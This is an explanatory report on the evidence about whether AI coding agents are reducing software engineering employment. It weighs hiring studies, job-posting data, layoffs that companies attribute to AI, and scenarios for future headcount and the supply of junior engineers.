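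Average technical hiring across the whole sample fell from about 55 workers a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot. The top figure holds only if every buyer reacted as strongly as the firms that bought Copilot because of a review.

The study doesn't establish whether firms hired fewer juniors because Copilot was doing their work or because managers expected it soon would. It also doesn't follow the people who weren't hired, some of whom may have found jobs at smaller firms or in other technical roles. Most importantly for the claim about agents, Copilot was a coding assistant, and the data end in June 2025. Raymond and Dillon think agents could strengthen the effect or extend it to more senior engineers, but that hiring could also recover if firms had expected too much of the tools.

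### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses more recent records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. It compares occupations rather than firms, dividing them into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace:

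89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment was 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed group as a whole grew by about 4%.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Separations fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Raymond and Dillon used a completely different method and also found fewer junior hires and no rise in departures, which makes both results more credible. Bhati cites a third study, by Anthropic, in which hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into the most exposed jobs slowed by about 14% but unemployment in those jobs didn't clearly rise.

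The 19% covers software engineers together with workers in other jobs, such as customer service, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out computer occupations altogether. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) cites Stanford research showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since 2024.

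Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap between the most and least exposed jobs. One reason for caution is that exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree. Adjusting for this roughly halves the gap, from 18 percentage points to nine. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be good at exactly what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.

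The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which was within the margin of error. But in professional, information and financial services, which employ many software engineers, it was above 20 points in both sources. The national figures therefore cast more doubt on the claim about the whole economy than on the claim about office work.

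### Why studies disagree

Other careful studies find little or no effect. Chen and Stratton found no change in the number of engineers that they could attribute to agents, but they couldn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that the link between AI exposure and lower employment weakened a great deal once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, the link remained. The difference may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts.

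Much of the disagreement stems from the hiring boom. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5% of technical headcount to 3.0% during 2021. It began to fall in March 2022, as the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates. That was eight months before the release of ChatGPT and ten months before the enterprise version of Copilot. In a comparison of hiring before and after November 2022, the end of the boom may therefore look like an effect of AI.

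According to Fortune (2026), Google economists responded to the first version of the payroll study by pointing to interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs barely changed, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. This test isn't conclusive, because its measure of sensitivity comes from interest rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. It may miss how higher rates affected software companies that relied on cheap finance.

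The timing is better evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation. In the early months of the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. It later fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the decline only reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 came after November 2022, and the gap kept growing after interest rates started to come down.

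Studies that compare firms can understate any job losses from AI coding agents, because fast-growing firms tend to buy new tools first. Results also depend on whether a study measures hiring or headcount, since hiring can fall sharply in a year when headcount barely changes.

A result for individual firms may not hold for the whole occupation. If large firms turn away 1,000 junior engineers and small firms hire them all, hiring falls at the large firms but total employment stays the same. If the large firms use AI to take customers from competitors, a study of only the large firms would not include job losses at those competitors.

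### Official counts of developers and programmers

The US government counts programmers and software developers separately. International Business Times describes programmers as people who write code to specifications, and developers as people who design systems and are responsible for projects. Calçado describes someone who mostly turns business rules into code, which is closer to the government's programmer category, although many people doing that work probably have "developer" in their job title.

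| Occupation | Employees | Official projection, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 (May 2025) | +10%, including testers |
| Computer programmers | 109,870 (May 2024) | −7% |

The developer count comes from officeblues.pages.dev and the programmer count from salarybyoccupation.pages.dev, which both republish the same government survey. The developer count is 2% higher than the May 2024 figure of 1,654,440 in *Software Developers salary* on bls-wages.pages.dev. In May 2024 there were about 15 developers for every programmer, so headlines about disappearing programmers are about a small and shrinking occupation. The survey covers only employees, so it misses freelancers (Wagedex).

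Someone can also move from the programmer category to the developer category without changing jobs very much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, notes that some programmers become software developers as they gain experience. If agents take over coding and employers give the remaining staff more design work, the number of programmers will fall and the number of developers may rise, even if the same people are still employed in the same places.

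The growth in developers is compatible with the Federal Reserve estimate of 500,000 missing programming jobs, because employment can rise and still fall short of what it would have been without language models. But a count from May 2025 provides almost no evidence about agents, which had only just gone on sale. The ten-year projections are only as reliable as their assumptions about what agents will be able to do in 2035.

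### Job postings

Job adverts are the most up-to-date evidence. The job site Indeed publishes an index of its US postings, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. The figures for software come from International Business Times, and the figure for all jobs comes from *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service.

| US postings on Indeed | Index |
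|---|---|
| Software, peak in 2022 | 233.8 |
| Software, low in May 2025 | 61.1 |
| Software, October 2026 | 78.1 |
| All jobs, 18 September 2026 | 103.45 |

Software job postings have risen 28% from their low but are still only a third of their peak. Relative to postings for all jobs, they are about 25% lower than before the pandemic.

The recovery in software job postings began around the time coding agents became available. Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's research arm, reports that software postings rose by almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Hiring Lab considers the timing too striking to ignore but acknowledges that it doesn't prove agents caused the rise.

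Job postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI between May 2022 and May 2026, but those same occupations generally recovered the most between May 2025 and May 2026. Hiring Lab suggests that AI may have gone from reducing demand for these workers to increasing it. But the occupations that had fallen furthest also had the most room to recover, and a rebound from an excessive drop would produce the same pattern even if agents had no effect.

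Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in software job postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37%, with some overlap. The growth in senior roles fits Raymond and Dillon's results. A council that wants one engineer to direct several agents would advertise for somebody who can spot a wrong definition of "resident", and that person is unlikely to be a new graduate.

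Job adverts don't always lead to hires, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. The recovery may also be uneven. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) concluded in November from data on more than 9,000 technology companies that demand for engineers had stalled. Indeed also carries adverts from insurers, manufacturers and public bodies, so hiring for conventional software could still be growing at those employers while it stalls at technology companies.

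### Germany, France and the UK

In most of the large, developed economies that Hiring Lab examined, software's share of job postings rose between January 2025 and June 2026. Germany and France were the exceptions, and in Germany the share kept falling. Companies there can buy the same agents, so the availability of agents doesn't guarantee a recovery in hiring. Hiring Lab suggests that companies in English-speaking countries adopted agents earlier, which could explain the difference. The state of German industry could also explain it, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

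Researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the UK as well as the US, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. The UK effects began in 2022, which raises the same doubt as in the US, since the hiring boom ended that year.

### Work that moves from suppliers to clients

Outsourcing and consulting firms do much of the world's conventional software development, which makes it hard to see where jobs are lost. Suppose a council pays an outsourcing firm for ten engineers, then ends the contract and hires two engineers of its own, who do the same work with agents. The council's headcount rises by two, and the outsourcing firm has ten engineers without work unless it finds another client. A study of organisations that use agents would record only the council's increase in headcount.

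When the Alberta government built PRISM itself, the bidders lost the work. Figures for the government's own staff would not show how many engineers the bidders would otherwise have employed on it.

Raymond and Dillon's finding on India doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only firms' own employees there, not engineers who work for a supplier. Their sample also includes only firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe, so it excludes Indian outsourcing companies such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys. Those companies could lose much of their work to clients' coding agents without affecting the study's results.

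Even a clear fall in a supplier's headcount could have several causes. Its clients may be building software in-house, cutting their budgets or switching to a competitor, or the supplier may be using agents to deliver the same projects with fewer people. Revenue helps to distinguish lost work from automation. Revenue and headcount should fall together if clients take work away, but revenue per employee should rise if the supplier automates its own work and keeps its prices. The two causes are harder to distinguish if clients demand lower prices because they know the supplier uses agents.

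### Which data cover the agents of 2026

Most of the best evidence predates the agents that companies now use.

| Data | Latest month | Tools covered |
|---|---|---|
| Official US count of developers | May 2025 | Mostly assistants; agents had just gone on sale |
| Raymond and Dillon | June 2025 | Copilot, as an assistant |
| Chen and Stratton, effect on employment | March 2026 | Agents, for about a year at most |
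| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | All kinds of AI, in all occupations |
| Indeed's software postings | October 2026 | Everything on sale, but with no comparison group |

The study with the most convincing method uses some of the oldest data, and the newest series can't be used to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Only the job postings data extend past the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, by just a few weeks.

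The payroll data allow a rough test of whether agents made a difference. The shortfall in young workers' employment reached 15% in the 32 months from November 2022 to July 2025, or about 0.5 percentage points a month. It grew by another four points in the 11 months to June 2026, or about 0.4 points a month. So the gap kept widening after agents arrived, but no faster than before. Because the figures cover every exposed occupation, slower changes elsewhere could hide a sharper fall among young software engineers.

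## Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Employment data can show job losses but not the reasons for them. Layoff announcements do include a reason, and in 2026 many US employers cited AI. However, companies choose which reason to give, often with investors in mind.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Suppose the firm that handles the council's online payments lays off 20 of its 100 engineers and credits AI. Any of these could be true:

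- Agents already do the work that the 20 engineers did.
- Managers expect agents to do that work within a year or two.
- The firm wants the 20 salaries to pay for AI subscriptions and computing.
- The firm hired too many people or is short of money, and AI sounds better.

AI contributes to the layoffs in every case but the last. But unless agents already do the engineers' work, the layoffs are not evidence that agents can replace them. Managers' expectations of AI may be wrong, and a firm can spend an engineer's salary on AI that does not do the engineer's work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that money for jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, according to International Business Times.

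Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for cuts that have other causes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial constraints. AI may still have been a real reason for some of these decisions, and companies may have emphasised it because it was the most flattering of several.

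### Block

On 26 February 2026 Block, which owns Cash App and the Square payment system, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more" (Kurtenbach 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Block's shares rose from $54.53 to nearly $69 in after-hours trading. The company also reported that day that its quarterly gross profit had risen 24%, so the layoffs may not explain the whole jump.

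Block's Jack Dorsey told Wired that AI tools went from being good at new products to being good at large code bases in December (Gizmodo, *The Curious Case of the Block 'AI Layoffs'*). But a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026), notes that his letter to staff focused more on what he expected to happen than on jobs AI had already replaced. Burleigh (2026) reports that Dorsey had worked out the "minimal number of people" needed to run the company.

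Block also had ordinary reasons to cut staff. Its workforce had grown from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, according to *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* (Small, 2026). Its share price had fallen by about 40% since the start of 2025. Zachary Gunn, an analyst at an investment bank for financial technology firms, told Bloomberg that the layoffs had more to do with years of bloat than with AI. Dorsey admitted that Block had over-hired during the pandemic but said it had since corrected this. But after the layoffs, Block still had roughly 6,000 employees, over 50% more than in 2019.

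Three weeks earlier, Block was already warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual performance reviews. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) described this as part of a broader efficiency drive. Dorsey blamed those cuts on poor performance. Gizmodo notes that the AI tools he later credited were already available, but accepts that something must have changed for a 10% cut to become a 40% one.

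Block also cut jobs outside engineering. Aaron Zamost, Dorsey's head of communications until 2020, heard from former colleagues that the company had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. Coding agents are unlikely to have taken over that work. Fortune (2026) reported that Block also cut some jobs focused on AI. None of these accounts gives the number of engineers among the 4,000.

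Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on Block's Cash App team, turned down a 75% pay rise and left. She wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI there. If Block had given the same rise to all of the 60% of staff it kept, its wage bill would have been about 5% higher than before the layoffs (0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05). But Takeda didn't know what her colleagues had been offered, and Block may have reserved such offers for people it badly wanted to keep.

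Within a few weeks, Block had rehired about four of the 4,000 people it laid off, in engineering, recruiting and other departments, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One rehired employee said Block's leadership had called their layoff a clerical error. So few rehires suggests that Block made mistakes in drawing up the list, not that it changed its mind about AI. Rehiring can be hard to spot, because a firm may bring people back as contractors or hire others to do the same work under a new job title.

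In August, after the layoffs, Dorsey said that AI was helping Block develop and ship products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, Block's gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.23 billion, and its adjusted operating income rose 92%. However, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. A company can lend more for several quarters using software it already has, so the rise does not necessarily reflect faster product development.

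Block's spending on product development is more informative. It fell by 11% to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report that presents the results as a sign that AI is filling the gap left by departing staff. Block's total workforce had shrunk by much more, about 40%. Spending may have fallen less because Block spared most of its engineers, raised the pay of those who stayed, or spent much of the saving on AI tools.

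### Snap and Intuit

Snap, which makes Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65% of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an activist investor had been campaigning for cost cuts. Snap had also lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017, and its shares had fallen more than 30% in 2026.

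Narayanan and Kapoor also think the pattern of Snap's cuts doesn't fit the AI explanation. They would expect cuts driven by AI to affect programmers and other exposed jobs across the company, but 150 of the cuts were in various roles in the augmented reality division. Those are only about 15% of the total, however, which leaves some 850 unexplained. Investor pressure and AI could also both have contributed. An investor can demand savings, and managers can then look for them in jobs they think agents have made unnecessary.

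Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, announced in May that it would cut about 3,000 jobs, or 17% of its workforce. Some news reports linked the cuts to deals with Anthropic and OpenAI that it announced at about the same time. The chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI" and that Intuit was removing management layers and "coordination-heavy roles". If so, Intuit was cutting managers and coordinators more than people who write code.

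Anyone who distrusts Dorsey's explanation has reason to be cautious about Intuit's denial too, because a company may play down AI to protect morale or avoid bad publicity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was more guarded in October 2025, telling analysts that the company's layoffs were not really AI-driven, "not right now, at least".

Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar mismatch in every story of AI-driven engineering layoffs they had examined by June 2026. A convincing counterexample would have to show which engineers left, that agents now do their work, and that the software is still as reliable. Block's third-quarter results don't show this because they combine engineering with lending and the rest of the company's business.

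### Counting the cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Through October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts. Through November, the total was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The monthly figures vary widely.

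| Period in 2026 | Cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| May alone | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| August–October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

A few large employers can dominate the monthly total of job cuts attributed to AI, so its fall in August and rise in November don't reflect changes in agents' capabilities. Block's layoffs alone were more than three times October's total of 1,265. Some of the cuts may also be years away. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons in November, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2026) warns that Challenger's series doesn't distinguish between cuts planned for the near and distant future, or between layoffs and jobs that disappear when people leave.

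There is no official count of how many of the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts affected programmers. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November, but that figure covers all their staff and every stated reason. In November the increase came largely from consumer goods companies and insurers. Even if every AI-attributed cut had affected a US software developer, the total would equal about 8% of the 1.69 million developers in the official count, or about 2% if a quarter had.

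Total announced cuts fell by 41% from the first 11 months of 2025, but more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. Technology cuts rose by 16%, so the overall fall is weak evidence that AI is having little effect. Still, in February Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would make cuts similar to Block's within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*), and after nine months that looks far from coming true.

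Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, said the firm's data did not show AI replacing workers en masse, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Challenger's count could be too high as a measure of AI's effect, because it includes cuts that companies blame on AI but make for other reasons. It could also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies never fill, and the hiring studies suggest that most of the adjustment happens this way.

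### What executives report and what firms tell New York

In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, published in January 2026, 21% reported large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% reported small or moderate ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had put into use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold gap in large cuts as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI.

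That reading may be right, but a firm that expects a new tool to save work might reasonably plan its staffing in advance. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, offers some evidence that many firms do this too early. He says that nine out of ten times, companies preparing AI-related layoffs don't have a tested system ready to fill the jobs when Forrester asks.

The 2% and 21% are shares of executives, not of jobs, so a large cut at a small firm counts as much as one at Block. They also cover all kinds of staff. The survey is hard to reconcile with a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, cited by Gizmodo, in which 90% of executives said that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years. If 60% of the executives in that paper had already cut jobs in anticipation of AI, at most 40% should have said so. The two surveys presumably asked different people different questions,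 so neither the 60% nor the 90% is a reliable estimate for firms in general.

New York requires companies planning large layoffs to notify the state, and since March 2025 the notice has included a checkbox for AI-related layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices (0.2%), according to Narayanan and Kapoor, who checked with the state's labour department.

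Challenger's 21% is more than 100 times as high as the New York figure. The two figures cover different places and periods, but both rely on what employers choose to disclose. Telling investors about AI may raise an employer's share price, while ticking a box on a government form brings no such benefit and could attract questions from officials, unions or journalists. Employers that cut jobs in anticipation of AI could also argue that AI had not yet caused the cuts. The New York figure is therefore probably too low, and announcements to investors probably overstate the effect. The notices also exclude smaller layoffs and unfilled vacancies.

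### Why these cuts may still matter

When managers lay off an engineer because they expect too much of agents, the engineer still loses the job, and the employer may not refill it. Suppose the council lets one of its four engineers go, and the other three keep the forms running by dropping work that nobody misses. The council then has no reason to hire a replacement, even though agents never did the departed engineer's work. Dorsey's claim that Block ships products faster could also be true because the company dropped unneeded work.

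Some experts also defend cutting quickly. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, told Bloomberg that anyone who had spent time with Claude Code or Codex could see how smaller teams could ship more. According to The Star, Kristina McElheran, who teaches management at the University of Toronto, said that a company sometimes has to do something big and irreversible to make everyone understand its new direction. On that view, a firm that keeps its old teams and adds agents may never find out how few people it needs. But it takes time to learn whether a smaller team is large enough. If the council's three remaining engineers stop checking residence rules, the council may not discover the mistakes until the law next changes.

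Much of the evidence against AI as a cause also predates the best agents. The Harvard Business Review survey came out in January 2026 and the New York count ends in May, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. AI-attributed cuts fell to their lowest level of the year in October, the month after Astra's release. But large companies can take months to plan a reorganisation, so one quiet month is weak evidence that Astra won't lead to layoffs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) quotes economists at Goldman Sachs who think that a wave of AI layoffs has yet to appear and expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027.

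## Engineering headcount if agents keep improving

Hiring and layoff figures up to late 2026 reflect the use of coding agents that people still supervise. If agents keep improving, the effect on headcount depends on which parts of engineers' work they take over next, and how soon.

Suppose a company's software department employs 100 engineers. Thirty write code, 40 review, test and maintain it, and the other 30 decide what to build and are responsible for the result. The table shows how many engineers the department would need in three cases. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

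| Work | Before agents | Agents write the code | Agents also review and maintain it | Agents match the best engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Review, testing and maintenance | 40 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Deciding what to build and answering for it | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Engineers needed for the same output | 100 | 78 | 35 | 5 |
| Output that would keep all 100 busy | 1 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times | 20 times |

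### Agents write the code

When agents write the code and people do the rest, premise 1 holds because agents can build conventional software. Premise 2 fails because maintenance still takes a lot of engineering labour, and premise 3 fails because this department never paid its engineers mainly for building. The department needs 78 of its 100 engineers, including five for the extra work of reviewing what the agents produce. Whether it keeps the other 22 depends on premise 4, but a department with a backlog could probably find the 28% more software to build that would keep them employed.

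Most roles remain, but the work changes. Feldt and colleagues give the example of a team that uses agents to prepare a software release. Somebody has to write the prompts for summarising what has broken, the checks that compare those summaries with the facts, and the rules for when an agent must stop and ask a person. Engineers would do much of this work instead of coding.

A firm has reached this point when its code output rises much faster than its finished work, code changes pile up waiting for review, and it hires fewer junior programmers but about as many senior ones as before. Studies of firms that use coding tools have found each of these signs, so much of the industry has probably reached this point already.

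### Agents also review and maintain it

Premises 1 and 2 now both hold. Premise 3 no longer matters much, because agents also do most of the work other than building. Only growth in demand can prevent large cuts, and the department would have to produce nearly three times as much software to keep everyone.

The 30 engineers who remain talk to the people who use the software, choose between conflicting requirements and decide which risks are acceptable. Another five check samples of the agents' work and deal with failures the agents can't resolve. Some of these jobs may go to people who aren't engineers. Regulation could protect others. Feldt and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, though that doesn't mean an engineer has to do the overseeing.

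Falling review time would be evidence of this case only if outages didn't also rise. Better evidence would be a system that gets through a change in the law, a major upgrade and a security fault without any engineer reading the code. Employers would also stop competing for experienced engineers. In the year to May 2026, senior roles still made up most of the growth in US adverts for software jobs, so few employers can have reached this point.

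### Agents match the best engineers

If agents keep improving, the headcount formula no longer applies, because agents can supply any extra software that people want. The table includes five engineers only because a law, an insurer or a customer requires a qualified person, and the number could be zero.

An AI company could reach the Automated Coder milestone used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and still be hiring engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that meets this test: if the leading AI company had to choose between its human software engineers and AI coding tools, it would keep the tools. The test compares engineers without AI to AI without engineers, but a company can have both. Suppose its engineers alone produce 100 units of work, its agents alone produce 120, and the two together produce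 300. The company would give up the engineers before the agents, yet firing the engineers would reduce its output by 180 units.

A more reliable sign would be that adding a good engineer to a team of agents no longer improves the result.

Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. He expects future jobs to be radically different. His argument against sudden job loss is convincing, because even if a perfect agent existed, an insurer would still have to buy it, test it and rewrite its contracts. But the insurer's engineering department could still shrink slowly.

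### How fast headcount can fall without dismissals

If a share q of engineers leaves each year and the department replaces a share r of them, then after n years it has

100 × (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

engineers. With 10% leaving each year and no replacements, 59 remain after five years (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If the department replaces 71% of leavers, in line with the estimated 29% fall in hiring at firms that bought Copilot, 86 remain (0.971⁵ ≈ 0.86).

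| Years | Nobody replaced | 71% of leavers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 97 |
| 2 | 81 | 94 |
| 3 | 73 | 92 |
| 4 | 66 | 89 |
| 5 | 59 | 86 |

A hiring freeze would bring the department down to 78 engineers in about two and a half years. Reaching 35 would take ten years, and few managers would wait that long if agents could already do the work. Layoffs therefore become much more likely once agents can review and maintain code.

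Employers have good reasons to prefer a hiring freeze to layoffs when possible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that dismissals require severance pay, hurt morale, and remove the unwritten knowledge that lets staff use AI effectively. A freeze can also lead to the loss of that knowledge, because managers don't choose who leaves. For example, the only engineer who understands the billing system may leave for a better offer.

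People also leave less often when other jobs are scarce. If only 6% leave each year, 73 remain after five years of replacing nobody.

Departures can shrink a single department faster than the whole occupation, because an engineer who moves to another employer is still an engineer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects about 106,100 openings a year in the US between 2025 and 2035. Roughly 18,500 of them come from growth. The other 87,600 replace people who retire or change occupation, about 4.4% of the workforce each year. At that rate, if nobody entered the occupation for five years, about 80% of the jobs would still be filled. The number of US engineers therefore can't halve in five years unless employers dismiss many of them or far more decide to leave.

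### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

Cutting junior hiring has a delayed effect. Suppose 30 of the department's 100 engineers are juniors, and juniors take five years to become experienced. Each year the department hires six juniors, six others become experienced, and six experienced engineers leave. It then halves its junior hiring to three a year.

The number of experienced engineers stays at 70 for five years, because juniors hired before the cut are promoted to replace those who leave. After that, only three are promoted each year while six leave, so 55 remain by the tenth year, when the manager who made the cut has probably changed jobs.

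A department that cuts junior hiring could still recruit experienced engineers from elsewhere, but this stops working if most employers make the same cut. Each employer saves money by leaving the training to others, and all of them then face a shortage of experienced engineers.

Students are already turning away from computing. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges in autumn 2026, by 12.3% at two-year colleges and by 10.4% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges, so students are choosing other subjects rather than skipping college. The number of new computing students probably fell by more than 12%, since many existing students will have stayed.

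AI isn't the only plausible reason for the fall in computer science student numbers. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most of those students presumably chose their subject by 2024, before the big companies released coding agents. The fall also follows a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025, so even after a 17% drop it had nearly twice as many as ten years earlier. At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 students in the current final year are taking the subject, compared with 34 in the year below.

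For now, junior posts are scarcer than graduates. If 100 graduates used to compete for 100 posts, and the number of graduates falls by 12% while posts fall by 40%, then 88 people compete for 60 posts, or about 47% more applicants per post. The 40% is the estimated fall for junior software engineers at firms that bought Copilot. But students who avoid the subject in 2026 won't be available in 2030, even if employers want them by then.

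One reply is that agents may replace seniors first. An agent may have the same knowledge as an engineer who has spent 15 years learning one database, in which case a cheaper junior with good judgement could direct it just as well. There is a little evidence for this. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, reports that hiring managers put more weight than before on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise. Yet Anthropic has been filling a smaller share of its technical posts with juniors, so managers there seem to think that judgement comes with experience.

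Agents may also change how people learn. A junior who no longer spends days writing routine code could see many more designs succeed and fail in a year. A salesperson at Anthropic with no programming background built a working data dashboard in three or four hours, according to 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. But students who built a website with an agent knew less about what their code contained.

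Even if learning became twice as fast, a department that hires three juniors a year would still gain only three experienced engineers a year. Faster learning would mainly help employers who had hired too few juniors recover sooner. Once they noticed the shortage and hired more, they would wait two and a half years for experienced engineers instead of five.

The shortage also disappears if agents improve quickly enough. A department with 55 experienced engineers has too few if agents only write code, but 20 more than it needs if agents also review and maintain it. A department that cuts junior posts is therefore betting that agents will take over senior work within about a decade.

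### Engineering jobs at the AI laboratories

AI companies use coding agents more heavily than almost anyone else, and they are still hiring. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That total includes sales, legal and office staff, but the number of technical staff has also risen.

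OpenAI announced in July that it would more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, expanding engineering among other areas (The News International, *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow*, 2026). FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which tracks public job boards, counted 749 open roles at the company on 21 August, some of them for software engineers. One of those adverts had been up for 2.9 years, so the count may overstate how many people OpenAI was about to hire.

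Juniors have done less well. At Anthropic, their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). The company also tripled in size over the past year, according to the same account. If its technical departments tripled too, the number of juniors doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 original technical staff.

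In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. Most managers had not, even though code submissions per engineer at the company had risen fivefold in six months.

Wilmers and colleagues think human attention has become the limit on what agents can produce. By August, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Three agents running for an hour count as three hours, so this isn't a sixfold rise in output. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the agent spends 80% of the time in such sessions waiting for a person to answer. Employees now spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt*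 (2026).

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this to research on automation since the early 1980s, which found that new automation gives people different work rather than less. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But people still limit the output of one of the most agent-heavy companies in the world, which fits the 78-engineer case much better than the 35-engineer case.

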